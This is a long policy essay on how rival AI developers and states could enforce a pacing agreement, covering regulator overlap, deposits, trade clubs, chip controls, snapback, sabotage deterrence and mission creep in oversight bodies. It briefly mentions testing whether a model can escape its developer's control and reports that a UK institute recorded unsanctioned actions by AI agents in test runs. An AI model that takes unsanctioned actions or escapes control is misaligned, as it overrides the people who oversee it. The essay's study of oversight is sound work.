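In aviation, two strong regulators have long overseen the same products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it the same month. Under an agreement between the United States and the EU, each agency relies on much of the other's work and re-examines only selected features, which saves both agencies years of duplicate testing.

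The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it properly. EASA relied on the same incomplete account and also missed the danger. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

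EASA behaved differently after the second crash. It grounded the 737 MAX a day before the FAA did, and told the FAA it would review the changes itself. It examined the whole flight control system, not just MCAS, and sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft. It let crews silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, temporarily barred some precision landings, and got Boeing to agree to develop a further check on the sensor readings. It cleared the plane in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

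A second opinion of that quality easily justifies ten weeks. The first acceptance added little, as a rough calculation shows. If two regulators each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw and work independently, both miss it 1% of the time. If the second accepts the first one's finding on four out of five features and checks the rest independently, both miss it 8.2% of the time, which is hardly better than a single regulator.

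AI oversight is already moving towards this kind of mutual recognition. Hadfield and Clark recommend it as a way for private regulators to work across borders, and SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits written for similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable. That makes sense for paperwork, but a second overseer should run its own tests for the few findings that matter most, such as whether a model can escape its developer's control. EASA also got its second chance only because the harm from the first failure was limited to the people on the two planes, and the harm from an AI failure may not be so limited.

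### The laxest regulator and the largest market

Polycentric oversight holds up well if one overseer is captured or mistaken, as long as the others work independently. It is much weaker against a developer that moves to a country with few rules. The European and Chinese rules apply mainly when a company offers a model or service in those markets. A company could train a model elsewhere and use it only to speed up its own research, which is the activity a pacing agreement most needs to cover. Moving is slow at present because frontier compute needs huge data centres and the United States controls exports of the best chips. But a government that wants those data centres has a reason to offer weak oversight in return.

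Large markets tend to concentrate rule-making in one jurisdiction. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect: companies often apply EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights under the EU's new privacy law to its customers worldwide. If AI developers do the same with EU safety tests, people in Brazil or Kenya may well be safer, but they won't be able to repeal the rules or vote out the officials who write them.

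The EU is still not a central authority in the strict sense, since a developer can leave its market. Meta partly did this in 2024, when it withheld some of its models from Europe and blamed the regulations. Leaving the United States would be much harder for the leading companies, because their staff and most of their data centres are there. If American rules became the world's rules, developers would have far less chance of escaping them, and the rest of the world would have no more say in them than it has in the EU's rules.

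## Punishing defection without a central enforcer

Inspectors and overlapping regulators can expose a breach, but exposure deters cheating only if a penalty follows. Rivals who accept no common authority have to punish breaches themselves. One of them must decide that a breach has occurred and take on the burden of responding, and the others must believe in advance that it would do so.

Resuming the race is the simplest response, because each party can judge the evidence and act without asking anyone. But it hurts those that kept the agreement, and a party that expects a race to end in catastrophe may not go through with it. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls that the strategist Thomas Schelling compared this problem to two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire, but either can make one more likely. A developer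 could similarly respond gradually, resuming one suspended training run for each run a rival starts. That threat is easier to believe than a threat to abandon every limit at once, though a cheat with a long head start might not mind a slow response.

### Deposits

A deposit avoids the problem of belief, because the cheat has already handed over the money and the others lose nothing by taking it. In the running example (3 a month for pacing, 5 for cheating unnoticed and 1 for racing), with δ = 0.8 and a detection lag of six months, pacing is worth 15 and cheating 19.8, so the threat of a new race is too weak. Suppose a cheat also loses a deposit D on discovery. A loss six months away counts for only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of its face value, so the deposit has to be at least

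**D = (19.76 − 15)/0.262 ≈ 18.**

That is about six months of pacing income. The same calculation gives the deposit for other lags.

| Detection lag | Deposit needed | Months of pacing income |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 0 |
| 6 months | 18 | 6 |
| 9 months | 55 | 18 |
| 12 months | 126 | 42 |

Deposits can therefore make up for detection that is a little too slow, but hardly for a lag of a year.

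Even the figure of 18 assumes that an honest developer could have withdrawn its deposit on the day of discovery. But if developers could withdraw at will, a cheat would do so in the fifth month, so the holder has to keep each deposit for at least the detection lag after a developer leaves. A six-month wait makes the money worth only about a quarter as much to the developer, so the deposit would have to be about 69 unless it earned enough interest to make up for the delay.

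The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement in 1981, when they settled the hostage crisis. Iran placed $1 billion in an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claimants, and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. A tribunal with three American, three Iranian and three third-country members decided the claims. Americans received more than $2 billion, but in the 1990s Iran stopped topping up the account, and nobody could make it resume.

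The holder of the deposits needs watching because it could misuse the money or have to obey its own government. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, much of it at a securities depository in Belgium. Chinese developers would probably not leave billions where the US government or its allies could freeze them. The parties could spread the deposits over banks in several countries and let a jointly appointed panel decide on forfeits. They should also agree that no party receives a forfeited deposit, because a party that could collect it would have a reason to allege a breach.

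### Clubs and trade measures

Exclusion from trade can punish parties that never paid a deposit or signed anything. Within a year of the Montreal Protocol taking effect, its members had to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members. Later they also banned exports of those chemicals to non-members and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

The earlier example of a ten-party pause shows why such restrictions work better as membership grows. Joining costs a developer 3 and adds only 0.5 to its own benefit, for a net loss of 2.5. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.4. With six members, the outsider loses 2.4 and still does better outside, but with seven it loses 2.8, so it joins, and the remaining outsiders then have even more reason to follow.

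The members could also discipline a fellow member. In 1995 Russia told them it would miss the deadline for ending production. They restricted its exports of the chemicals, and several governments helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. The money probably made Russia more willing to accept the restrictions.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether trade penalties could hold a climate agreement together. In his model, 15 regions choose whether to join a club that charges an agreed price for carbon emissions and puts a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a tariff, no region joins. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, nearly all of them join if the tariff is a few per cent, but at $100 a ton some stay out even with a 10% tariff. The threat of a tariff is believable because a low tariff slightly benefits the countries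 that impose it.

A long AI pause probably resembles the $100 case, since it would cost a leading developer far more than a small tariff could. Trade measures work better for less demanding commitments, such as admitting inspectors, and for countries that care more about using AI than leading in it.

MIRI, whose researchers drafted the superintelligence treaty, proposes a coalition that would combine penalties with rewards. Members would get access to supervised computing clusters, and poorer members would also get technical help. In addition to the export controls, members would ban imports of AI services from outsiders. A member could leave, but it would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and the coalition could still act against it if it raced to develop AI. These terms make leaving to cheat much less attractive, but no country could escape the coalition's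 power by leaving.

Companies can exclude each other too, within the limits of antitrust law. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* proposes an intermediary that would arrange deals between AI companies to share data and computing, spend its fees on safety research, and shut out any company that bypassed it. The threat could work because there are few companies, so losing future deals would cost more than dodging a fee would save. Medieval Maghribi traders disciplined dishonest agents in a similar way. But the deals would speed up AI development, and by the paper's own account, the proposal fails if the safety research also makes models more capable.

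### Punishment by the suppliers

Export controls let the few countries that control the chip supply punish everyone else. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment. Each of these countries can decide on its own to deny a licence, without a vote or a trial.

When a country cuts off a rival's chips, its own companies bear part of the cost. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after the United States began requiring licences for its H20 chip in April 2025. The target may also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which many high-technology industries need, and suspended them for a year after the US and Chinese presidents met. A country that depends on its rival for something else therefore can't freely use the threat to cut off chips,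 even though the threat is believable.

Denying new chips is also a slow punishment, because a defector keeps the chips it already has. Cutting off rented computing takes effect immediately, but only against developers that rent abroad.

The present US chip controls are a poor model for enforcing an agreement, because they don't depend on how China behaves in AI development. A punishment deters cheating only if a country can avoid it by complying. To use the controls this way, the United States would have to relax some of them when an agreement began and restore them after a breach. It would give up some of its advantage at the start, and Chinese companies could stockpile chips while the controls were relaxed.

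Governments can apply the same controls to their own companies. In 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The order shows that a government could quickly penalize a company for breaking a pacing agreement, though this order was not such a penalty.

### Snapback and breakout time

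The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way to restore United Nations sanctions that no country could veto. The UN had lifted the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Normally, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have vetoed new ones. Under the deal's snapback rule, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions returned automatically unless the council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, which would let the sanctions return.

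Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint under the rule on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned a month after the complaint. Russia and China could not stop this, although they refused to accept it as valid.

The rule worked as designed but did not save the deal. Iran had been exceeding its limits since 2019, and Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States was the first to abandon the deal, leaving in 2018 and restoring its own sanctions. Iran had no comparable penalty to impose on Washington and could only stop honoring its own commitments.

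An AI agreement could use snapback to restore chip controls. The accuser would in effect decide whether there had been a breach, which invites abuse. If each of five parties has a 5% chance a year of making an accusation in bad faith, there is a 23% chance each year that at least one does. Requiring two accusers would reduce the yearly chance of controls being restored in bad faith to about 2%, if the parties acted independently. An agreement between only the United States and China would need other countries to take part to use this safeguard.

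The negotiators of the Iran deal also set limits to keep Iran at least a year from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so that others would have time to respond if it broke the agreement. This margin is called breakout time, and a proposal from September 2026 would build an AI pause around it. The proposal would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need an estimated two to three years to reach a dangerous level, defined as AI that fully automates its own improvement or enables biological attacks. Because such estimates are so uncertain, the proposal asks for two to three years to be confident of at least one.

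The proposal estimates that fully automated improvement is one to two years away, so the pause would have to undo some existing progress. Companies would delete the weights of their strongest models, including GPT-6. But the best models that anyone can download are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can delete every copy of them. Adding the two estimates gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months at the current pace of progress, which may miss even the lower end of the target. Researchers would also remember how they built the deleted models. The proposal accepts that the parties would therefore have to restrict chips as well.

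The proposal would make the limits adjustable. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority overseeing the pause could order further deletions. This is sensible given how fast AI changes, but a body that can order companies to destroy their best products has considerable power over them. The Iran deal used fixed, negotiated limits, which were less adaptable but left less to anyone's discretion.

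### Threats to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a much harsher punishment, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks et al. assume that states would be tempted to do this anyway, since none could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. To make that temptation less dangerous, states would discuss what they consider intolerable, respond in steps so that the other side could back down, and use the threat to obtain inspections.

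The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a condition for a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile. The prize must exceed

**[I + (1 − π)D]/π,**

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I is the cost of the attempt and D is the damage from a nuclear war. If π is 0.5 and I is 1, the prize must exceed 12 when D is 10, and 102 when D is 100. The more destructive the war, the stronger the deterrent. In the paper's AI race, D drops out of the condition because waiting doesn't protect a state from a catastrophe that its rival causes. MAIM would restore a deterrent by threatening the project before anyone wins.

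Critics doubt that states could agree on when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is an obvious trigger. For AI, Hendrycks suggests that the trigger could be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the latest possible moment to respond, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit is.

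Vagueness is more dangerous when states can't see what their rivals are doing, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises. The threat is supposed to get rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't see. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most forecasts give states months or years to notice automated research before it produces superintelligence. They also point out that poor visibility makes an AI race dangerous with or without MAIM. But a state that has promised to act on its suspicions needs good evidence more than one that hasn't.

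It is also unclear how much the threat of sabotage would deter. Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A state may therefore go ahead despite the threat. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. The reply is that even a failed deterrent slows the racing state, by making it spend money on protection, and reveals that state's intentions. But if sabotage only delays a project, a state that badly wants to stop it may threaten something worse than sabotage.

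The risk of war is the most serious objection to MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce it. They intend MAIM to last only until states can verify an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater nuclear risk. It also predicts that MAIM will be temporary, because better algorithms will eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary.

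In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but if they are even roughly right, MAIM is too unreliable to be the main protection for an agreement.

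MAIM also requires states to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed, which makes theft easier too. Mazarr, at RAND, would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects and disperses its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, favour resilience too in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, but say that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI. The strategy could make an AI race less likely to end in war without slowing the race.

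### Who can punish the strongest party

Only powerful states can impose the punishments most likely to work against a determined cheat. A country that controls the supply of chips can hurt a developer that would willingly forfeit a deposit to gain a decisive lead. But that country also has less to fear if it breaks the agreement itself. The United States could cut off Kenya's access to advanced chips for cheating, but Kenya could do almost nothing to punish the United States for doing the same.

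The United States and China can at least hurt each other. Acting together, as they would on the proposed Executive Council, they would come close to being a central authority over other countries. Deposits spread the power to punish more evenly because the strongest party has to put up money too. A larger deposit from the leading developers would help, but no sum is likely to deter a government that expects to win permanent dominance.

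## How coordination bodies become central authorities

A coordination body can become a central authority without its members planning it. This can happen through mission creep, the growth of a body's tasks and powers beyond those its founders gave it. For example, rival AI companies might appoint inspectors to count chips, later ask them to judge training runs, and some years after that need their permission to train anything.

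Members can also widen a mandate openly, by amending the founding treaty or passing a law, so that the people it will bind can object before it takes effect. That isn't creep, even if the body ends up just as powerful. A wider mandate may also be good. Two useful questions in each case are whether the members consented and whether the body needed the new power.

### How a mandate grows

A mandate can grow by several routes, and often by more than one at once.

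| Route | How the body gains power | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Members give it a task they can't do themselves | Rivals let their joint inspectors decide when a pause ends |
| Expertise | Its staff know more than the governments that supervise them | Only the inspectors understand the tests, so they in effect choose the thresholds |
| Spillover | One task proves impossible without another | A limit on training fails without a limit on chips |
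| Emergency | A crisis brings powers that outlast it | An agency halts one model after an attack and keeps the power to halt others |
| Strong member | One member uses the body for its own ends | A government obtains rivals' secrets through the inspectors |

*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, treats member governments as principals who hire an international organization as their agent. They hire it for skills they lack, or to have a neutral party settle disputes. Because the agent knows more about its work than they do, it can do things they didn't want. Governments can respond with stricter rules, audits or budget cuts, but they first have to agree among themselves.

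A unanimity rule protects members of a coordination body from new obligations at the start, but it can later make the body's powers hard to withdraw. If ten members can withdraw a new power only unanimously, and each has an independent 20% chance of liking it, the chance that all ten want it gone is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The body would keep the power almost nine times out of ten, even though most members would usually dislike it.

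Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that the staff of these organisations don't need selfish motives to expand their work. People defer to them as impartial experts, which lets them define problems, and the definition often determines who has to solve them. In AI, inspectors who decide what counts as capabilities research would also decide how much of a company's work a limit on that research covers. Barnett and Finnemore also describe several harmful bureaucratic habits, including one in which staff make an exception to a rule, nothing goes wrong, and the exception gradually becomes normal practice.

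The idea of spillover comes from Ernst Haas, who studied the European Coal and Steel Community in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). A common market in coal doesn't work well if each government can give its own mines cheap rail freight, so control over coal creates pressure for control over transport. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows the same logic, extending control from training runs to chips and then to research. But members can resist this pressure. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from European meetings for about seven months, partly to stop a move to majority voting. For years afterwards, governments rarely outvoted one another on important matters. Haas later lost confidence in the theory.

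How a coordination body's emergency powers end matters at least as much as how they begin. Suppose a body without these powers has a 10% chance each year of gaining them in a crisis, and a body with them has a 5% chance each year that its members withdraw them. In the long run, the body will hold them two-thirds of the time (0.10/(0.10 + 0.05)). If the chance of withdrawal were 50% a year, it would hold them 17% of the time.

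A powerful member can misuse a coordination body without changing its mandate. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Many of the inspectors were on loan from governments. Later that year, the Security Council replaced the inspectorate with one whose staff worked for the UN. Inspectors inside AI companies would have access to much more valuable secrets.

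### Four mandates that grew

The founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who met at Bretton Woods in 1944, wanted it to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates and lend to countries that temporarily couldn't pay for their imports. The exchange-rate system collapsed between 1971 and 1973. Members kept the IMF and amended its charter, which from April 1978 gave it a duty to monitor their exchange-rate policies.

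The IMF's loan conditions came to cover much more of borrowers' economies, without any amendment to its founding treaty. Guidelines from 1979 told staff to keep conditions mostly to broad measures such as government borrowing. But Barnett and Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that when programmes failed to fix a country's deficit, IMF economists concluded that they had to change more of its economy. In 1986 the IMF began a lending scheme for structural reform in poor countries. In January 1998, during Indonesia's financial collapse, the IMF got the country to promise to end a monopoly in cloves.

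Members consented to the 1978 change, though three-fifths of them, with four-fifths of the votes, could bind the rest. Indonesia also signed its programme, but it badly needed the money. In *Refocusing the IMF* (1998), the economist Martin Feldstein accepted that such reforms might be helpful but thought the IMF should demand only what a country needed to regain access to credit. This rule seems right to me for any body that deals with members in distress, because they will agree to almost anything. In 2002 the IMF retreated somewhat, issuing new guidelines that staff should ask for fewer structural changes.

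The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gained the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria after another body lost it. Its own inspectors had established whether someone had used chemical weapons there, while a joint team with the UN named the perpetrators. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the joint team's renewal in the Security Council. On 27 June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff name the perpetrators. In April 2020 the new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017.

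The vote easily passed the required two-thirds, but Russia argued that the change needed an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which any member, including Russia, could have blocked. The majority widened the mandate over the objection of the members most likely to suffer from it. I think this expansion is the easiest of the four to justify. An inspector who can confirm an attack but not say who did it gives other states little basis for a response. The investigators also still can't punish anyone. Inspectors of an AI agreement could likewise be asked to say who was responsible for a serious breach.

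The Security Council widened its own powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its binding decisions had normally dealt with a particular conflict or country. Resolution 1373, which it adopted unanimously 17 days after the attacks, ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. The resolution had no end date. It also didn't define terrorism, so governments could use it against their opponents.

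Much of the resolution came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. The fifteen governments on the Security Council had in effect imposed parts of that treaty on all 189 UN members. The members had agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the council's decisions, but it is doubtful that they had agreed to let it write general laws. The council needed to act quickly, but it is less clear why the rules had to be permanent, since the treaty itself came into force the following April, helped by the resolution's call for states to join it.

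The European Union's flexibility clause shows how a central body's powers can grow even when every government has a veto. Under Article 235 of the 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community, governments could take measures that the treaty's aims required but its text did not authorize, if they all agreed. Joseph Weiler recounts in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991) that they used the clause sparingly until a summit in October 1972, when they agreed to make full use of it. They then used it for regional aid and environmental protection, including a 1979 law on wild birds, although the treaty had no chapter on the environment.

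Until a 1987 amendment, the European Community had no explicit environmental powers, but Article 235 of its founding treaty let ministers act unanimously to pursue the Community's aims where the treaty gave no specific power. They used it to pass a common law on wild birds, which was reasonable because birds cross borders. But the clause also let ministers agree in Brussels on measures that would have needed approval from national parliaments as treaty changes. The European Court of Justice set a limit in 1996, when it ruled that the Community could not use the clause to join the European Convention on Human Rights because the change would be too fundamental. An AI inspectorate jointly controlled by the United States and China would carry a similar risk, since the two governments could agree to expand its powers at other countries' expense.

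### Bodies that wither

All four bodies are well known partly because they grew, so they are poor evidence of how often bodies grow. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 10% as dead and the other 38% as "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that over a third of intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist.

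Other coordination bodies survive without growing much. ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, has kept to its narrow job for more than 30 years.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay alive if their staff had some autonomy and if they could attract good people. The same conditions can let staff drift away from what members want, so founders who remove every chance of creep may end up with a zombie organisation. AI bodies would struggle to recruit in any case. Karpf mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, far more than most public inspectorates could offer.

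A trade organisation that keeps operating but no longer does its job wastes some money, but an AI inspectorate in that state could be dangerous. Companies might keep limiting the pace of their AI development because they trusted inspections that no longer caught anyone, while a company that cheated moved ahead.

### From voluntary evaluators to a power to block training

Amodei's plan of September 2026 began with voluntary evaluators. By the end of November he wanted a law that would let the government block training. The history doesn't support calling this mission creep, in which a modest scheme turns into a powerful regulator.

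Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called in June for binding law modelled on aircraft regulation, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to stop the deployment of a dangerous model. It added that tougher measures might be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI became more like nuclear material than like aeroplanes. The September plan was itself only partly voluntary. Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators, but Amodei called on governments to require the same of other leading companies. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also favoured checkpoints, under which a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use.

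Comparing the June and November proposals is more useful. The November proposals appear in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The June position on state law comes from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework that accompanied the essay of the same name.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Deployment of a model | Commercial release, and training and use inside the company |
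| Grounds for blocking | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds these up | The first three, and "other key national security risks" |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | None proposed | 60–90 days |
| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law would replace them where it covers the same functions | Federal law would mainly set a minimum |

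Most of these changes would give the federal government more power. The phrase about national security worries me most, because governments tend to interpret it broadly. In June Amodei had insisted that the power be limited to the four named risks. The change on state law is an exception, because states could set stricter rules.

Amodei wants a law, rather than just promises, mainly because even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company to put the public at ..." (quoted in Stanton). Bostrom makes the same point about any dangerous step that many actors can take independently. Amodei doesn't want a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

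Congress would have to debate and pass his proposals, so adopting them would not be creep. Creep could start afterwards, wherever the law left the agency discretion. For example, Freedom Bunker, a website that covered the essay, reports that a qualified agency could extend the waiting period of 60–90 days. Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so officials could change which one leads by extending the wait for one and not another.

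The agency might have good reasons to keep extending the waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

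In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At the rate in the 60-day case, 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, gaining a year would take a wait of about 174 days. It might take longer, since the rate was 2.6 in the 14-day case and so seems to fall as waits lengthen. An agency that took the goal seriously would probably first ask for much longer waits. If companies then found ways around them, it would ask for control over the older models too. This would be the kind of spillover Haas described, and it could happen even if the officials were entirely sincere.

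### Who checks the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the single point of failure in the November essay's plan. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he objects that the essay doesn't cover how to align the people who could switch AI off, though it covers AI alignment at length. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut others out.

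The charge that Amodei ignores the officials is exaggerated. He wants any decision to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret judgements, and in June he asked for protection against political favouritism. But he describes what a good process would be like without specifying who could overrule the agency, how quickly, or on what evidence. Anthropic's draft bill was clearer because it left the decision to a federal judge, but it covered only near-term dangers.

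Other critics expect a regulator that is too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will be, so approving models one by one could give companies "a stamp of approval" while they carry on dangerously. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes all three.

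Zvi supports compulsory risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He suspects that a company could easily satisfy the letter of such a rule, since Anthropic already wrote one framework for California's law and keeps another as its real policy. This weakens the argument that a regulator would become too powerful. In the literature on delegation, an agency gains power because it knows more than those who supervise it. An AI regulator would know more than Congress but less than the companies, at least at first, so it might be more likely to be misled by them than to dominate them.

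Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doesn't trust Anthropic, the company behind it. According to Common Dreams, he points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was the October draft, which would restrict the government's power to block models. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, and says it could easily prove him wrong by backing one. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so Congress will be able to test Bullock's prediction fairly soon.

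### The changing remits of AI bodies

Governments have already changed the remits of their AI bodies several times, mostly without legislation. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, removed bias and free speech from its remit, and gave it a team on criminal misuse. It has also begun studying how AI agents behave when left to work alone. In late July 2026 it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker. Despite these changes, the institute still can't compel companies to do anything.

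The American counterpart changed direction more sharply. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing models for security risks, but was also told to look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI also belongs to the international network of AI institutes. A member with those instructions has an obvious motive to use shared tests to favor its own country, as in the strong-member route.

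Coordination bodies may be given more tasks over time. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier models. It would strengthen CAISI and have it measure how far AI is improving itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. If so, Congress could approve one task for CAISI and then find that it required several others. The Institute for Progress wants national AI institutes to work together on the technical means of verification, which would move them from testing models towards policing agreements.

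Coordination bodies can also become central authorities openly rather than by creep, and the FRONTIER Act is an example. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill's sponsors introduced it in July 2026, seven weeks after the release of a 269-page discussion draft that contained its main provisions. That is very fast for Congress, but companies, states and campaigners could still read the text and try to change it.

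When the AI companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. By December the government's AI task force had agreed mild deadlines with the companies for promises that originally had none. But an intelligence chief has powers that an ordinary standards office lacks, and a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from him. Without a statute, it is also difficult to say when such a body has exceeded its remit.

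Blocking legislation may encourage this kind of growth. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. Officials would still need to respond to dangerous models, and they would use whatever powers they had, much as the OPCW's members did after Russia's veto. The Commerce Department had already done something similar in June, when it restricted Anthropic's newest models with export controls, which Congress created mainly to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

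## Rules that keep a coordination body limited

The founders of a coordination body can make mission creep harder by writing limits into the agreement before the body has staff, money or a crisis to deal with. Each limit also makes the body slower or weaker, so the drafters of an AI agreement can't simply adopt every limit in its strictest form.

### Powers, people and money

A closed list states everything a body may do and forbids the rest, so the body's staff can't claim implied powers. AI Frontiers comes close to this with its proposal for read-only inspections. A closed list can also be too rigid. Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria, for example, could not name an attacker until members widened their mandate. A list limits a body best when it names actions, such as reading logs, rather than aims like "preventing dangerous AI", which could justify almost any power.

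When separate bodies inspect, judge and punish, no single organisation can make an accusation, uphold it and impose the penalty. Nuclear safeguards work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors report to a board of member governments, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. The weakness of this arrangement is delay. The board referred North Korea in February 2003, but the council imposed its first sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. An AI agreement would need a deadline at each stage.

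Jointly appointed staff on fixed terms are harder for one member to capture, and they have less time to expand their own power. But the body loses their experience when they leave. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons normally limits staff to seven years, and it has since let some former inspectors return.

If members must renew a body's budget, they can restrain the body without amending its charter. But a large contributor can also withhold money to punish the body for something unrelated to its spending. The United States, which paid 22% of UNESCO's budget, stopped paying in 2011 because the organisation had admitted Palestine.

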